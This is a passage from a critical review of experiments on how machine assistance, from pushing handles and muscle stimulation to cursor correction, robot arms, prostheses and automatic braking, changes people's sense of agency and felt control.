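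Berberian also worked on a later study with broadly similar results. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) studied interfaces made up of several coordinated modules. Across nine levels of assistance, more help reduced the sense of agency, regardless of task difficulty.

### A handle that pushes the hand

*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment from the Technical University of Munich in which the machine acted directly on the hand. On each trial, twenty-two young adults held a motorised handle and moved it from a starting point to whichever of three platforms lit up as the target. The platforms were 15 cm away, one straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to either side. A mirror made the cursor appear in the same plane as the hand.

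In one block of trials, the handle pushed toward the lit target. In another, it pushed toward one of the other two platforms, chosen at random, and in a third it did not push. The push began 200 ms after the movement started, lasted 300 ms and peaked at 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Help counted as appropriate when the force pointed toward the goal the experimenters had set, so the machine never had to infer what the person wanted.

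The experimenters made the cursor lag behind the hand by 300, 500 or 700 ms to create an interval for participants to judge. The target turned black when the hand reached it and white again when the cursor did, and participants estimated how long it had stayed black. After each block of 135 trials, they rated their agreement with four statements, including one about whether they felt they were controlling the cursor's movement.

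Endo and colleagues also calculated how much of the force that moved the handle came from the person. They first removed the forces that cancelled each other out:

cancelled force = ½ × (size of human force + size of machine force − size of the two combined)

The person's share is the human force left after any opposing machine force cancels part of it, divided by the total force that moved the handle. If the person pushes forward with 8 newtons and the machine adds 2 in the same direction, the person's share is 80%. If the machine instead pushes backward with 2, it cancels 2 of the person's 8 newtons, and the person's share of the remaining 6 is 100%. The share therefore describes effort, not how much the person determined where the handle went.

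| Push on the handle | Estimated minus actual delay (ms) | Rated agency (0 to 1) | Person's share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −56.0 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Toward the target | −77.6 | 0.68 | 77.4% |
| Toward another platform | −46.9 | 0.56 | 80.3% |

Endo and colleagues emphasise that people felt more agency when the handle pushed them toward the correct platform than when it pushed them toward the wrong one, although they contributed less with the correct push. Agency ratings were highest when the handle did not push at all. The difference in contribution was small, at about three percentage points, possibly because the platforms were close together and a push toward the wrong one could still carry the hand partly forward.

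Even the comparison with misdirected force is weaker than it appears in the summary. The difference in ratings between correct and incorrect force narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p < 0.07). Only the difference between incorrect force and no force was clear. The type of force had no significant overall effect on the time estimates (p = 0.115), but its effect depended on the delay. Estimates were shorter with correct force or no force than with incorrect force at 300 and 500 ms, but not at 700 ms.

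Endo and colleagues standardised time estimates and ratings within each person and found a correlation of −0.41 between them. This amounts to averaging 22 correlations, each based on three data points, so it is open to the same objection as the autopilot correlation. They call the relationship mild and advise caution in interpreting it.

Endo and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency depends more on the match between a movement and its desired outcome than on physical effort. Predictability could also explain their result. The correct push always went where the person was already heading, while the incorrect push could go either of two ways, so the correct push was easier to predict. If binding mainly reflects how well people can predict events, as Woolford and Suzuki argue, this difference alone should weaken binding with the incorrect push. Endo and colleagues reply that even the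 incorrect push was fairly predictable because there were so few directions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the incorrect push always go toward the same wrong platform.

The correct push slightly reduced participants' effort but didn't improve their performance. Trials took 543 ms on average, with no significant difference between conditions, and participants reached the wrong platform or otherwise failed on only 2.7% of attempts.

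### Speeding up a press with electrical stimulation

In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) looked for a form of assistance that leaves binding intact. Seventeen people held down a switch, released it when they chose and pressed it again as fast as they could. Electrodes on the forearm made the finger bend at one of six moments, from 0 to 100 ms after the release. In a sham condition, participants felt a current that did not move the finger. A tone sounded 250 ms after each press, and participants read the time of the press or the tone from a Libet clock.

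Stimulation made presses significantly faster when it came 0 or 20 ms after the release. The perceived time of the press shifted significantly toward the tone only when stimulation came at 20 ms. Nagai and colleagues therefore selected 20 ms as the timing that speeds up an action and preserves agency.

These results do not show that the 20 ms timing was special. The average shift was 23 ms both at that timing and in the sham condition, where it was not significant because people varied about twice as much. At 60 ms the average shift was larger, at 31 ms, but not significant. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two conditions differ.

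Ratings, however, were significantly lower in all six stimulated conditions than in the sham condition, and Nagai and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures conflict. In a further experiment with ten people, stimulation at 20 ms again made presses faster. Ratings did not differ significantly from those in the sham condition, but the sample was too small to rule out that stimulation lowered them.

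### Where the experiments agree and clash

The pointing and autopilot experiments varied how much the machine helped, and in both, binding was weaker with more help. The Munich experiment varied the direction of the machine's push while keeping its strength constant. These findings are compatible, but the Munich conclusion that binding survives as long as the machine serves the person's goal does not hold for the pointing task, because binding weakened there even though the software pulled toward the target the person had chosen.

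The two papers' results differ most on how correct assistance compares with no assistance. In the pointing task, interval estimates were about 27 ms longer with medium assistance than without it, which suggests weaker binding. The Munich results suggest stronger binding, since estimates were about 22 ms shorter with a correct push than without one. Neither paper reports a significant difference for this comparison, although it matters most to somebody deciding whether to switch the assistance on.

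The effects also appeared at different delays in the two experiments. Assistance affected estimates at 300 and 500 ms but not 700 ms in Munich, and at 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not 750 ms in the autopilot task. A window that shifts with the task could explain this, but it could also explain almost any other pattern. Coyle and colleagues averaged over their three delays, so their results cannot help resolve this.

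Ratings of control were more consistent than binding. They fell with each increase in automation in the autopilot task, and they were highest when the machine did not move the hand in the Munich experiment and the larger stimulation experiment. This agrees with a 2022 review by Wen and Imamizu, which Le and colleagues cite as evidence that people who share control with a machine often have a weaker sense of agency than people who act alone. Coyle and colleagues did not collect ratings of control, so it is unknown whether their participants would have reported a loss of control at medium assistance.

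None of the participants had trouble controlling their movements, and they seldom missed in the pointing and reaching tasks, so cue integration would not predict that assistance would increase their feeling of control. Assistance can do little to improve the success of someone who can already hit the target, and that person may notice only that the cursor or handle moved in a way they did not command.

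## Screen experiments in which corrected input felt more controlled

In several screen experiments, people reported more control when a program corrected their input than when it carried out every command. The increase appeared mainly in tasks that people did badly without help. In most of these experiments, participants did not know that the program was helping.

### Difficulty lowers felt control by itself

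Correction can make people feel more in control partly because difficulty reduces that feeling, even when the machine follows their hand movements exactly. In *Control used and control felt*, Potts and Carlson asked students to click circles about 23 cm from the cursor's starting point. The circles came in four sizes, with radii from 0.27 to 1.90 cm, and no software altered the mouse movements. After each block of eight circles, 36 students marked on a line how much in control they had been. The average mark was 71% of the way along the line for the largest circles and 55% for the smallest.

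Misses probably don't explain the whole difference. These students made 0.20 extra clicks per circle at the largest size and 0.28 at the smallest, so they did fairly well even in the hardest condition. Clicking a small circle also takes longer and needs more fine adjustment, which may feel like a lack of control.

Another 49 students marked what percentage of their total control they had *used*. Their answers went the other way, rising from 57% for the largest circles to 72% for the smallest. The wording of the question could therefore decide the result of a study on assistance. If software makes a target easier to hit, people may say both that they were more in control and that they used less control.

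### Ignoring wrong turns

In the dot-steering experiment by Wen and colleagues, 17 students did 60 trials each, 20 at each of the three response delays. At each delay, the computer ignored wrong turns in ten trials and carried out every key press in the other ten. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had over the dot on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Key presses ignored with help | Time to reach the square with help | Rated control with help |
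|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter | Higher |

People rated their control higher at the two delays where help made them faster. At a delay of 100 ms, the program discarded nearly a third of their presses, but this changed neither their speed nor their ratings.

With help and a 400 ms delay, people did about as well as they did without help and with a 100 ms delay, but they reported less control. The delay apparently lowered felt control directly as well as by slowing people down.

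Wen and colleagues say that the assistance reduced people's actual control by about 42%, the average share of ignored presses. They count every ignored press as lost control, which is doubtful when the dot responds late. Holding down a key turned the dot at 190 degrees per second during the first second. If someone released the key when the dot pointed at the square, the delayed commands would keep turning it by another 19 degrees with a 100 ms delay, 76 degrees with 400 ms and 133 degrees with 700 ms. By ignoring turns away from the square, the program would presumably have prevented much of this overshoot and left the dot on the heading the person wanted.

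The assisted dot may therefore have moved more as people intended while responding to fewer of their key presses. If so, the comparator model could also explain the higher ratings, provided that the brain predicts the intended heading rather than the effect of each press. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the one Wen and colleagues prefer, that people infer they are in control when they do well.

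Wen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings to support their explanation. In the model, assistance had no direct effect on felt control (coefficient 0.00) but a small positive effect through better performance (0.13). Delay lowered felt control both directly (−0.25) and indirectly (−0.11).

Wen and colleagues say that the model fitted the data very well, but it would have fitted any data from this experiment perfectly, because delay and assistance were uncorrelated by design and the model connected every other pair of variables. An earlier version with two separate measures of performance fitted badly. Performance and ratings were both outcomes of the experiment, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't establish which caused the other. The coefficients do suggest that people hardly reacted to the ignored presses themselves, which fits their later reports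 that all but one of them hadn't noticed many commands failing when the dot was heading for the square.

### When people watch for ignored commands

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) used a similar task in *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* to study whether success changes how people perceive delays. The dot responded after one of seven delays, from 0 to 480 ms. After each trial, participants said whether the dot's response had been delayed and then rated their agency.

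In the first experiment, the program ignored wrong turns in half the trials, which removed about 32% of the key presses. When the delay was 160 ms or more, the 16 people in the analysis reached the square faster with this help. At 480 ms, they also reported a delay less often with help. Wen and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that success strengthens the perceived link between an action and its effect.

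People rated their control lower with help at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 ms, and their ratings did not differ significantly at 240, 400 and 480 ms. At 160 and 320 ms, they felt less in control even though they were faster with help, the opposite of the 2015 pattern.

The instructions probably account for much of this. The experimenters told participants to give a lower rating if they noticed that some key presses had not worked, and a higher one if the dot had responded to every press, however late. The ratings therefore partly measured whether participants had noticed the ignored presses. Each press also turned the dot by 20 degrees instead of 10, which made a missing turn easier to see. More than half of the participants said afterwards that presses sometimes failed when the dot was heading straight for the square.

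The second experiment removed the square. Sixteen other students steered the dot as they pleased for 8.3 seconds, and in half the trials the program ignored a random 32% of their presses. Compared with the other trials, they rated their agency lower at every delay and reported delays more often when the true delay was 320 ms or less.

Wen and colleagues conclude that success made people less sensitive to delay even though the computer ignored some of their commands. This is plausible, but the second experiment both removed the goal and discarded presses at random instead of discarding the wrong ones. People may notice a randomly discarded press more easily than a discarded mistake. To test whether people need to see how well they are doing, an experimenter could discard random presses while keeping the square on the screen.

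### Shrinking a tracking error by fixed amounts

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in steps, which neither of these studies did. A wide white bar moved unpredictably from side to side, and participants used a joystick to keep a thin black cursor at its centre. The program reduced the distance between cursor and centre by a fixed percentage. At 33%, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off appeared 67 pixels off, and at 90% it appeared 10 pixels off. This is blending in which the machine's command is always correct, so the percentage is the arbitration weight α.

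Two experiments with 30 people each tested different levels, and the first also included two levels at which the program *increased* the error. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed. The table compares each level with trials in which the cursor followed the joystick without any change. Differences in rated control are absolute values, in standard deviations.

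| Change in error | Experiment | Rated control | Size of difference | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% larger | First | Lower | 0.75 | Lower |
| 33% larger | First | No significant difference | 0.44 | Lower |
| 33% smaller | First | Higher | 0.65 | Higher |
| 66% smaller | First | No significant difference | 0.39 | Higher |
| 80% smaller | Second | No significant difference | 0.33 | Higher |
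| 85% smaller | Second | No significant difference | 0.32 | Higher |
| 90% smaller | Second | No significant difference | 0.26 | Higher |
| 95% smaller | Second | Lower | 0.54 | Higher |
| 100% smaller | First | Lower | 0.58 | Higher |
| 100% smaller | Second | Lower | 0.64 | Higher |

People's ratings of their own performance broadly kept rising as help increased. At full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre however they moved the joystick. They rated their performance much higher than they did without help but reported less control over the cursor, so success alone was evidently not enough to make them feel in control.

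In Ueda and colleagues' experiments, felt control was reliably higher than the unaided level only at 33% automation. It did not differ significantly between 33% and 66%, and from 80% to 90% it did not differ significantly from the unaided level. These comparisons support a weaker claim than Ueda and colleagues' conclusion that automation increased the sense of agency until it exceeded 90%, when the sense of agency began to decline. They also write that ratings in the second experiment had started to fall before 80%.

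The 90% figure is the turning point, defined as the level of help beyond which felt control drops below the unaided level. Felt control could be highest anywhere between 0% and 80%, so the summary would mislead a designer looking for the amount of help that feels best.

The results also do not establish that control feels the same at 90% as without help. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.63, almost as large as the increase at 33%. That increase was found in a single comparison, and the second experiment did not repeat the 33% condition. The first experiment mixed helpful trials with trials in which the program made people perform worse, and the contrast might have affected how they used the scale.

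### Why success might count for more

A common explanation is cue integration, in which people give more weight to more reliable cues. With a delay of 100 ms, someone who presses the right key twice expects the dot to turn 20 degrees and sees almost at once whether it does. At 700 ms, several presses may be waiting to take effect, so it is hard to tell which press caused which turn. How quickly the dot reaches the square may then be better evidence of control than any individual turn.

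Wen and colleagues explain their 2015 results in this way, but the results don't show that the weights changed. The program did not make people faster at 100 ms, so they had no extra success to take credit for. Ratings would therefore have risen only at 400 and 700 ms even if success had counted equally at every delay. The cue integration account would also lead us to expect ratings to fall at 100 ms, where the motor cue should have been reliable and nearly a third of the presses had no effect. Ratings did not fall, perhaps because people didn't notice that some presses had no effect.

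A better test varies success separately from the reliability of the link between action and effect. Oishi and colleagues did this in their steering experiment by also varying the dot's delay. Participants felt more in control when the delay was shorter, and the researchers concluded that this effect was independent of that of success.

*Am I in control?* (Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction directly. Participants steered a spaceship along a winding path while the program added either a little or a lot of noise to their key presses. After each trial, the program showed a gain of four points, a loss of two, or a neutral grey circle. Participants did not know that each type of feedback appeared equally often, regardless of how well they had steered. They then rated their control over the steering from 1 to 7. The analysis included 48 people.

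Giersiepen and colleagues predicted that the feedback would affect ratings more when the noise was high. Noise lowered felt control, and negative feedback lowered it more than positive feedback raised it, but the effects of feedback did not depend on how difficult the steering was. Together with the result of Oishi and colleagues, this suggests that people use success as a cue to their control regardless of how reliable the link between action and effect is. The prediction could still hold for assistance itself, because a score that appears after a trial may affect felt control differently from a dot that visibly goes where the person wants.

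The tracking results are also hard to explain if people combine visible error and the mismatch between joystick and cursor using fixed weights. As α rises, the error shrinks and the mismatch grows, both at a constant rate if people steer equally accurately at every level of help. Felt control would then follow a straight line from no help to full automation, so it could not be higher at 33% than with no help and then lower at 95%.

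Ueda and colleagues therefore suggest that the weights also change with the amount of help. Participants never saw where their own cursor would have been, so at 33% they had little reliable information about the mismatch and relied on how well they seemed to be doing. At 95% the mismatch was too large to miss. Ueda and colleagues predict that the turning point would come even later with a slow machine such as a tanker, whose response to the controls is hard to predict.

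A simpler possibility is that people steered less accurately with more help. In the recordings Ueda and colleagues present, the joystick strayed further from the target as help increased, presumably because people could no longer see most of the errors they would otherwise have corrected. The mismatch would then grow faster than α, which could produce the rise and fall without any change in the weights. In a later analysis of the second experiment, Ueda and colleagues found that felt control was lower when the gap between actual and visible performance was larger, which fits both explanations.

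Both explanations imply that people with slow or noisy devices might gain more from correction than people with a good mouse, but a study of a prosthesis found no such benefit.

### Hidden help and misattribution

Participants in the 2015 and 2021 experiments may have felt more in control because they misattributed the program's improvement to their own actions. Wen and colleagues told participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but not that the program would help. That warning may even have widened the difference in ratings, because participants could take an overshoot by the unaided dot as a moment when it was out of their control, and the assistance prevented many of those overshoots.

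Ueda and colleagues did more to hide the help. They kept the cursor invisible for the first five seconds of each trial so that nobody would see it move before touching the joystick. The cursor also disappeared whenever someone stopped moving it for more than a second. This was meant to keep people steering, but it also largely prevented them from letting go of the joystick to see whether the cursor would follow the target by itself.

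People discount help when they can see it. Metcalfe and Greene (2007) had participants move a box with a mouse to catch falling Xs, and in one condition the game counted near misses as catches. Potts and Carlson stress that people caught far more in this condition but felt only slightly more in control, presumably because they gave the computer much of the credit. Wen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that performance affects how much control people feel, even when they know that an outside factor has improved their performance. The two descriptions are compatible if people credit most of the improvement to the computer and some to themselves.

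Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that computer assistance still increased the sense of agency after they had told participants about it, according to Ueda and colleagues. Inoue and colleagues' title describes the improvement as "self-attributed even with knowledge of assistance". The effect therefore probably does not depend entirely on people being unaware of the help. Misattribution remains possible, because someone can know that a program helps and still overestimate their own part in a particular success. To distinguish justified credit from misattribution, an experimenter could show participants what their input would have done without help and then ask them to rate their control again.

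Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the operator's sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator being aware of it. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with machines and may keep operators engaged enough to notice a failure and take over. They add that deliberately inducing these illusions raises ethical questions.

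The tracking task also shows a practical risk. When the program removed 90% of people's error, their ratings did not clearly show that they felt less in control than they did without help. If the program had suddenly stopped, the visible error would have become ten times as large.

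## Ratings of control with robot arms, prostheses and cars

People who steered a robot arm or operated a simulated prosthesis reported less control when the machine helped them, although the help improved at least one measure of performance. Drivers in a simulator reported no loss of control when the car braked for them, but nobody had told them that it would.

### A robot arm with a known goal

Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to use a joystick to steer a robot arm's gripper to a spot just in front of a small can of tomato paste. Pushing the stick moved the gripper forward, back or sideways, and twisting it moved the gripper up or down. The robot's own command always pointed straight from the gripper to that spot, so at α = 1 the gripper went straight there whichever way the person pushed the stick.

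Each person did five pairs of grasps without knowing α. The second grasp in each pair used a different α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). After each pair, participants said which grasp had more assistance, or that the two were equal. They also rated four statements about the second grasp from 1 to 5: that the arm moved as if it was obeying their will, that they felt they were controlling it, that it did *not* move as they intended (scored in reverse), and that they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

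All four ratings fell as α rose. On every statement, ratings differed significantly between all pairs of levels except 0 and 0.25, and 0.75 and 1. Collier and colleagues suggest that changes in automation may make little difference near either end of the scale. However, the statistical test treated the 120 answers to each statement as if they came from 120 different people. A test that compared each person's own answers might have detected smaller differences, so designers should not conclude that a robot can take over a quarter of the command without reducing the user's sense of control.

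Participants knew that the robot was helping, because the researchers had explained α with a diagram and let them practise with a dial that changed it. During the test, they judged both how much help they were getting and how much control they felt. Someone who has just decided that a grasp involved a lot of help may lower their rating of control to be consistent. Whenever the levels of help differed by at least 0.2, more people were right than wrong about which grasp had more, but most people called a difference of 0.1 equal.

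People also tended to feel more in control on grasps where the gripper took a longer path (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between sense of agency and performance. The correlation is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 120 observations are five grasps from each of 24 people, so they are not independent. The 95% confidence interval would be 0.38 to 0.64 if they were independent, and 0.15 to 0.76 if each person's five grasps carried no more information than one.

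Raising α straightens the path by design and also lowers the ratings, so path length and ratings would correlate even if nobody's rating depended on their path. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people have to give up a short path to feel in control. Comparing grasps at the same α would be more informative and might well show the reverse. At α = 0, for example, someone who wanders off course could feel less in control than someone who steers straight to the can.

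Path length is also a narrow measure of performance. A person who moves the gripper 30 cm sideways and then 40 cm forward covers 70 cm instead of the 50 cm diagonal, but hasn't made a mistake. The paper gives no success rates for these grasps. If nearly everyone reached the can at every level of help, the help gave people little extra success to take credit for, and cue integration would predict the fall in ratings that Collier and colleagues found. Unlike most assistive robots, this one also never had to guess which object the person wanted. A wrong guess would presumably lower the ratings further.

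### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues propose the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the person's command and the executed one, as a proxy for the sense of agency. The table gives examples for two commands of equal strength.

| Angle between the person's command and the robot's | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 40° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
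| 170° | 5° | 85° | 165° | 170° |

If the person pushes 40 degrees to the left of the robot's commanded direction, the arm departs from the person's command by about 10, 20 and 30 degrees at the three middle levels. These steps are even only because the two commands roughly agree. When the commands are almost opposite, the arm moves nearly in the person's direction at α = 0.25 and nearly in the robot's at 0.75, so a small change in α around 0.5 can reverse the arm's direction.

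The larger average angles mostly came from grasps that people rated below 3, the neutral point of the scale. This supports the measure only weakly, because the paper plots the relationship without giving a correlation and α again affects both the angle and the ratings. Any measure that grows with α would have looked about as good. Collier and colleagues also suggest that the angle reflects the *feeling* of agency and not the judgement, but they checked it against ratings, which mostly reflect the judgement.

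A further limitation is that the disagreement angle measures whether the arm goes where the person steers it, but not whether their steering causes the movement. In the first row of the table, the person pushes straight toward the can, so the angle is zero even at α = 1, when pushing in any other direction would have produced the same movement.

### A dial for the assistance

In the second part of the study, the same 24 people set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during each grasp. They picked up a thin water bottle from the side, which was fairly easy, and a golf ball from a tee, which required more precision. Each person did eight trials, 192 in total. The researchers told them that speed did not matter.

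The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of trials, around 1 in 20.3% and exactly 0 in 4.7%. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and Collier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn people to that value. An average near 0.5 could mean that people liked an even blend, didn't care, or were too busy with the joystick to reach for the dial.

In 66.7% of trials, α stayed constant throughout the movement. In at least 13% of all trials, or about 25, people must have turned the dial before they began to move and then left it alone, because α could have been constant near 0.5 in at most 53.6%. When people changed α during a trial, they nearly always did so only once. The change was large enough for them to notice, by the threshold from the first part, in 15.6% of all trials.

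Participants set the dial near full automation about four times as often as they set it to no automation, although full automation had received some of the lowest ratings of control in the first part. They did not rate their control while using the dial, so it is unknown whether choosing the level of help themselves made them feel more responsible for the movement.

### A gripper that closes by itself

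Many people with limb loss use a prosthetic hand without a motor. A cable connects the hand to a harness on the opposite shoulder. The user closes the hand by moving that shoulder and feels the grip as a pull on the cable. Such a hand makes the user aware of any movement they did not cause. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested how this awareness affects the sense of agency in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*. Twenty people without limb loss used the harness to control a virtual gripper on a screen, while a motor reproduced the pull of the cable.

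Participants held an object lightly in the gripper. After a random interval, the floor beneath the object vanished, it began to slip, and they had to stop it as quickly as possible. In seven conditions, the gripper closed a further 8 mm by itself over 200 ms, starting 0 to 600 ms after the slip began, which was enough to stop the object even if the participant did nothing. The gripper's movement was added to the participant's own, so participants could cancel it by relaxing their shoulder. In the eighth condition, the gripper did not help. After 20 trials in each condition, participants answered four questions about agency, which gave a total score between 4 and 28.

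Immediate help reduced the slip by 25.0 cm on average. The benefit shrank as the delay grew, to 2.5 cm at 500 ms, and was no longer significant at 600 ms. Agency scores mostly rose with the delay, but they were significantly lower in every assisted condition than without help. The loss was smallest at delays of 400 and 500 ms, close to the median reaction time of 380 ms. The title's "agency-preserving" is therefore too strong, because even the best-timed help reduced agency.

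The evidence that agency *peaks* near the reaction time is also uneven. When help came before the person's own median reaction time, agency scores rose as it got closer to that time (r = 0.63). When help came later, scores fell with further delay, but this correlation was weaker and not quite significant (r = −0.33, p = 0.06). Davis and colleagues did not directly compare the 400 and 500 ms delays with the others. Some participants also liked the 600 ms condition and said the robot seemed to react to their movement and secure the grip.

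Part of the drop in ratings at short delays may have been accurate reporting. With a delay of 0 or 100 ms, the gripper finished its extra closing within 300 ms, before the median participant had started to react. One of the four statements was "I was responsible for stopping the object", and participants who disagreed with it in those conditions were often right.

Better performance did not preserve participants' sense of control, although it seems to have done so in some of the screen experiments. Participants thought the help improved their performance at every delay, even at 600 ms, where it made no measurable difference. They perceived the greatest improvement when the help came earliest, which was also when they felt the least agency. On average, they also noticed the help in every condition. They had practised both without help and with immediate help before the experiment, so they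 knew what to look for.

Davis and colleagues expect the best delay in a real hand to be shorter, perhaps 200 to 300 ms. Their participants used an unfamiliar device with a large, slow joint, and the emulator did not let them feel the object's weight. People who have worn a prosthesis for years may also react differently from 20 young adults who had worn the harness for two hours.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

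Davis and colleagues borrowed the idea of matching the reaction time from *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019), which used electrical muscle stimulation. Twelve people had to tap a target with their ring finger as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen. On each of 50 trials, a pulse to the forearm bent the finger at a random moment, from 200 ms before the target appeared to 400 ms after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling of the current. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

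Ratings of control averaged 1.25 when the pulse came at about the same time as the target. They averaged 6.81 when it came about 300 ms later, but by then people were reacting by themselves and the pulse didn't make their taps any faster. Between these timings, ratings were lower when the pulse sped up the tap more. They averaged 5.13 for taps up to 80 ms faster than usual and 1.89 for taps around 160 ms faster.

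Kasahara and colleagues describe 80 ms as a sweet spot that speeds people up without drastically reducing agency, but their fitted curve is less encouraging. Predicted agency ratings fall smoothly from about 5.7 with no speed-up to about 4.9 at 40 ms and about 4, roughly the middle of the scale, at 80 ms. At 80 ms, then, people are as likely to disown the tap as to claim it, and a designer who cares more about agency should choose a smaller speed-up.

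The second experiment confirmed that timing matters. Twelve other people received the pulse either as the target appeared or 160 ms later, a delay that should make the tap about 80 ms early. They rated the later pulse significantly higher than the earlier one, but significantly lower than sham stimulation, which did not move the finger and so left the tap voluntary. Even the later pulse therefore reduced the sense of agency compared with a voluntary tap, although the paper's subtitle describes faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency" and Davis and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant loss.

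When participants relaxed and let the current produce the whole movement, their average rating was 1.1, even though the pulse came at the same favourable moment. Good timing therefore preserves some agency only when the person also intends to move.

A fixed delay cannot account for what the person means to do. In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the stimulator sent current only after detecting the electrical activity that appears in a muscle just before it contracts. Reactions were still about 23 ms faster than without stimulation, because an electric pulse contracts a muscle faster than the nervous system does. In a further task, 12 people had to press a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. The table gives their average ratings of control from 1 to 7.

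| Light | Stimulation triggered by the person's own muscle | Stimulation after a fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Green (press) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Red (keep still) | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The low rating for the fixed delay under the red light is unsurprising, since the current made people press when they were trying not to. Under the green light, people wanted to press in both conditions, and average press times differed by only about 10 ms (242 and 232 ms). They still felt much more control when the stimulation depended on their own decision. The red light may have contributed to this difference, because in the fixed-delay condition the device had repeatedly overridden them in the same block, and half of the participants said they became confused about whether they or the device had started a movement.

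Tanaka and colleagues say their technique preserves agency, but they compared it only with the fixed delay. They collected no ratings for unassisted presses, so their results can't show how much agency people lost. *Primed Action* (2025) uses magnetic pulses to the brain that are too weak to move the hand but help the person start the movement sooner. This preserved the sense of agency better than muscle stimulation did, but according to Tanaka and colleagues it saves only 8 ms.

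People may more easily tolerate a machine that acts early when it does not move their body. In *Humans progressively feel agency over events triggered before their actions* (Toma, Mattout and colleagues, 2023), players of an online game raced the computer to click a target, and whoever clicked first supposedly triggered an animation. An algorithm predicted each click from the player's earlier movements and the start of the current one, and usually began the animation before the click. When it did, the animation came 78 ms early on average, yet players said they had clicked first in 74% of these trials. They said this more often with practice, even after the researchers accounted for the algorithm's improving accuracy.

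The gap was about the same as the 80 ms at which people in the stimulation study were divided about whether they had tapped, but the two numbers measure different things. Players had a reason to say the animation was theirs, because clicking first meant winning the game. It was also partly theirs, since it depended on how they were moving.

### A car that brakes before the driver

*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) found that automatic braking improved driving performance without a measurable loss of felt control. In the study, 19 men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. Another car overtook them, cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to either 46.8 or 28.8 km/h. The driver had to slow down, then follow at a steady speed and distance. In half of the 40 trials, the simulator started braking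 100 ms after the other car slowed, whereas drivers in pilot tests took about 700 ms to step on the brake. It braked only while the driver's car was faster than the one ahead, and for at most four seconds.

After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the car's speed. The average was above 5.1 in every condition, with no significant difference between assisted and unassisted trials (p = 0.89). Drivers thought they drove better with the help, and they did keep a steadier speed once the braking was over, but their distance to the car ahead was not significantly steadier. Nobody crashed with or without help, so the experiment does not show that the braking prevented collisions.

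Wen and colleagues conclude that drivers maintained their sense of agency. With 19 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to about half a standard deviation in either direction, so a moderate loss is still possible. Drivers also gave their rating for a whole trial of at least 20 seconds, and they alone controlled the speed for most of that time.

Still, the system did a substantial part of the braking. At its rate of deceleration, it would have slowed the car by about 11 km/h before a typical driver's foot reached the pedal. That is about four fifths of the slowing needed when the other car dropped to 46.8 km/h, and about a third when it dropped to 28.8 km/h. The effect of the system's help on felt control did not differ significantly between the two cases, although help should have lowered felt control more in the milder case if that feeling depended on the driver's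 own share of the braking.

Wen and colleagues attribute the result to shared intention, because they designed the system to do what the driver was about to do anyway. They note that the finding may not extend to systems that act against the driver's intentions. But shared intention can't be the whole explanation. The car braked about 600 ms before the driver without lowering the sense of agency, whereas the automatic gripper, which also did what its user wanted, lowered it severely when it helped several hundred milliseconds before the user's reaction.

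The drivers had much less chance to notice the help. Nobody told them about it, and the simulator stayed still, so they could not feel the car slow down before they touched the brake. When they pressed the pedal, the car was already slowing, as they would have expected. They rated their performance higher with the help, so they perceived some difference, but they apparently attributed it to driving better. An earlier study by the same group found that driving automation lowered the sense of agency considerably, so this result may not hold for assisted driving in general.

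### Correcting the output of a brain–computer interface

A brain–computer interface translates brain activity into commands, often with many errors. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) point out in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* that its users have less control than people who move their own limbs, and get none of the sensations of moving. Researchers can therefore use such interfaces to study correction in people whose unaided control is poor.

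Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) altered what people saw in response to their decoded brain activity in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. Mismatches between the brain activity and the visual feedback were associated with a weaker sense of agency, as the comparator model predicts for ordinary movements. The exception was mismatches that corrected an action the person was controlling poorly.

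*Mine Works Better* also reviews experiments that made the interface look more successful than it was. In one, people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded to 80% of their attempts. When the experimenters added false successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. Inflated feedback helped people who had been doing badly to produce the right brain activity more often, but people who had been doing well got worse.

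### Why hidden help on screens gave different results

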